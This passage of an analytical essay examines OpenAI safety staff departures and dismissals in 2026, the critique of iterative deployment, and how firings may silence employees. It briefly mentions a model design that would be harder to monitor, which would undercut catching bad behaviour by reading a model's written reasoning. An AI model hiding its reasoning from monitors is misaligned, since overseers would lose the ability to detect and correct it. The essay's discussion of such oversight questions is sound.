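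Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces passages of the essay from TechCrunch. Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. He calls this trial and error and argues that it "guarantees periodic failures", which are growing in scale as models become more capable. He wants AI companies to operate "like nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with enough backup systems that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

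OpenAI had already defended its approach in a statement that thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company expected AI to improve through a continuous series of systems rather than one dramatic leap, and concluded that the best way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It also argued that releasing models gives society time to adapt.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the lessons from each launch cut the chance of a serious failure on the next one by 20%, but that the damage from such a failure grows by 50% with each model. Expected harm then rises by 20% per launch (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), and by the twelfth launch it is more than seven times what it was at the first. If damage grew by only 10% per model, expected harm would fall by 12% per launch, and OpenAI would be right. The argument therefore depends on whether safeguards improve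 faster than the possible damage grows, and neither side has published a measurement of that.

Robinson also wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping airplanes in the air or nuclear reactors from melting down. Hiring such people seems sensible, but it won't help much if managers keep overruling them to meet a launch schedule. NASA employed many such people and still lost two shuttles. Airlines also learned much of what they know about safety from crashes, and Robinson objects to roughly that way of learning.

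Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company doesn't let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". OpenAI had recently done both. He also promised tighter security in testing, more work with outside evaluators and better real-time monitoring. His reply answers part of Robinson's criticism, but pausing after a failure is still learning by trial and error.

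In the quoted passages, Robinson does not accuse anyone of lying, hiding test results or punishing people who spoke up. He was unusually well placed to notice if executives had tampered with the launch reports, but his silence is only weak evidence that they didn't, since he presumably still owes OpenAI confidentiality and would be criticizing his own work.

His explanation for leaving also suggests that lack of time can keep staff silent even when they aren't afraid to speak. He wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for change, but wrote that he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting that we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". If every week has a deadline, a concern that would take a month to investigate may never reach a manager. His account supports the link between rapid growth and lost warnings, even where leaders are honest.

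### Three dismissals over sensitive information

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the outside nonprofit that examined the attack. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". According to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), the company later spoke of a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose any specific violation.

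The three describe different reasons for their dismissals. Korbak said OpenAI told him, only orally, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes a post in which he called the firings "pretextual."

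Wang said that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. The company had given her access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and its IT staff had not revoked that access when she asked. The executive's messages appeared among her own. She said she opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

On October 8, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the board's safety committee and two advisory groups. They denied leaking to The Information for a September article about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They said the leak had damaged their own effort to get companies to agree on limits for such designs. People currently catch some bad behavior by reading a model's written reasoning, and the three feared that newer models would make this impossible.

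They worried most about their former colleagues, whom they described as "afraid to speak". They said OpenAI had been writing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went on, so conduct that seemed normal in September could get someone fired in October. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to keep its models open to monitoring, and to tell staff clearly how they could work with outside groups.

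OpenAI denied retaliation. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In an internal memo, an unnamed research leader praised the three researchers' work, agreed with their recommendations, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), the company said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated clear policies. It told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

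Parts of the letter favor OpenAI. The three said that until their last week they could raise concerns and disagree openly, and that the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. Having just lost their jobs, they had little reason to flatter it. In July, 394 OpenAI employees had signed Pacing the Frontier, a petition asking the industry to slow down the most advanced AI. That was probably less than 9% of the staff, but it is still a lot of people openly disagreeing with the business they work in. If fear spread through OpenAI's safety teams in October, it was fairly new.

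Neither account has been independently tested. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) reported on October 11 that OpenAI had not directly answered questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects employees who raise concerns. METR declined to comment. In December, the White House said that six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors. That agreement should make the researchers' first request harder to abandon, but hiring auditors doesn't establish what employees may tell them.

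### How even a justified dismissal can silence people

Even if OpenAI is entirely right about the three researchers, their colleagues can't see the evidence. They know only that people who spoke publicly about safety and worked with outsiders suddenly lost their jobs.

When a company fires outspoken safety researchers, a reasonable colleague would become more cautious. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 20 punish outspoken employees, and 12 of those fire a few outspoken safety researchers over a year. The other 80 are fair, but eight of them also fire such researchers, for good reasons. An employee who knows only that their company is among the 20 that fired researchers should raise their estimate of the chance that it punishes outspoken employees from 20% to 60%. At the eight fair companies, that fear is mistaken but reasonable, and the company loses just as many warnings as if the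 fear were correct.

The rest of the damage comes from employees not knowing where the limits are. An employee who knows exactly which documents to keep private can talk freely about everything else, but one who doesn't may stop answering METR's emails altogether, even about harmless matters. The boldest people may leave, and new employees will follow the example of the cautious ones who remain.

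In 2024, OpenAI fired safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what information the company meant. Aschenbrenner later said OpenAI had told him he was fired rather than just warned because of a memo he had written about its security and shared with directors. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

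A company can't solve this problem by never dismissing safety staff. OpenAI's models and security flaws are valuable to thieves, and an exemption for researchers who speak up would encourage people to speak up shortly before breaking the rules. OpenAI may also have legal reasons not to discuss former employees, or be unable to describe a leak without repeating the leaked information. Joshua Achiam, who left OpenAI in July 2026, accepted that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he said the kind of information the three had allegedly mishandled mattered a great deal, because the dismissals were so serious.

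OpenAI could have reassured its staff without publishing secrets. It could have given the three researchers written reasons that disclosed only what they were entitled to know. It could also ask the board's safety committee to check whether employees who broke the same rules, but had never criticized the company, received the same punishment. If they did, the company could say so without naming anyone. If only the outspoken employees lost their jobs, the directors would learn of a disparity that executives might not have reported to them.

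### What people who leave can prove

Only some of these former employees accused their companies of misleading people. The table covers the public statements described here and two others from OpenAI. In 2025, Brundage accused OpenAI of rewriting its history in its statement on iterative deployment, according to Fortune (2025). Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, wrote in a farewell message that his team was becoming a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI, according to Windows Central, citing WIRED. Jason Kwon rejected such criticism in an internal memo.

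| Who left | Main complaint | Did they accuse the company of misleading people? |
|---|---|---|
| Leike | Products came before safety | No |
| Brundage | Limits on publishing; the company's account of its past | Yes, about its history |
| Cunningham | Research was turning into advocacy | Yes, about its research |
| Coxon | Companies are racing toward dangerous AI | No |
| Robinson | Trial and error is too risky | No |
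| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Their dismissals were unfair and frightened colleagues | Yes, about why it dismissed them |

None of the three accusations is that an executive hid a test result from the board. Together, they support commercial pressure as an explanation more than lies spreading from the top. But these people are a poor sample of safety staff, because those who leave OpenAI contented, or for a quieter life, don't usually write about it in outlets such as The Atlantic. Robinson hired a public relations firm to help him, though he said the decision to speak out was his alone.

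Critics also question the motives of people who speak only after they have made their money. 爱范儿 reports that some readers of Robinson's essay wanted every such writer to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. This disclosure would be useful but hard to interpret, because a rich former employee can afford to tell the truth, while one who still owns shares may lose money by telling it.

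Employees who stay know more than former employees about what is happening now, but their salaries, their unvested shares and often their friendships depend on the company. The research leader who wrote that OpenAI never fires people for raising concerns was a current employee. A current employee's public statement that colleagues were afraid to speak would be stronger evidence than a letter from three people who had lost their jobs, but a frightened employee is unlikely to make one.

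Agreement between the two groups is therefore stronger evidence than a statement from either. Hubinger had a job to protect when he backed Coxon's warning about the danger, so their shared view is good evidence of what people at Anthropic believe. OpenAI's memo and the researchers' letter also agree that the company used to encourage open disagreement. They differ on whether it still did after October 1, which only current staff can answer.

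In 2024, current and former OpenAI employees asked for a right to warn the public. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, published in response, noted that the harms from language models had so far been "funnier than they have been terrifying". Even an honest person bound by confidentiality can describe a fear or a culture but often can't produce the message that would prove it. Readers then tend to judge the warning by how much they trust the speaker, so a calm person with a real but confidential document may persuade fewer people than an eloquent one with only a forecast.
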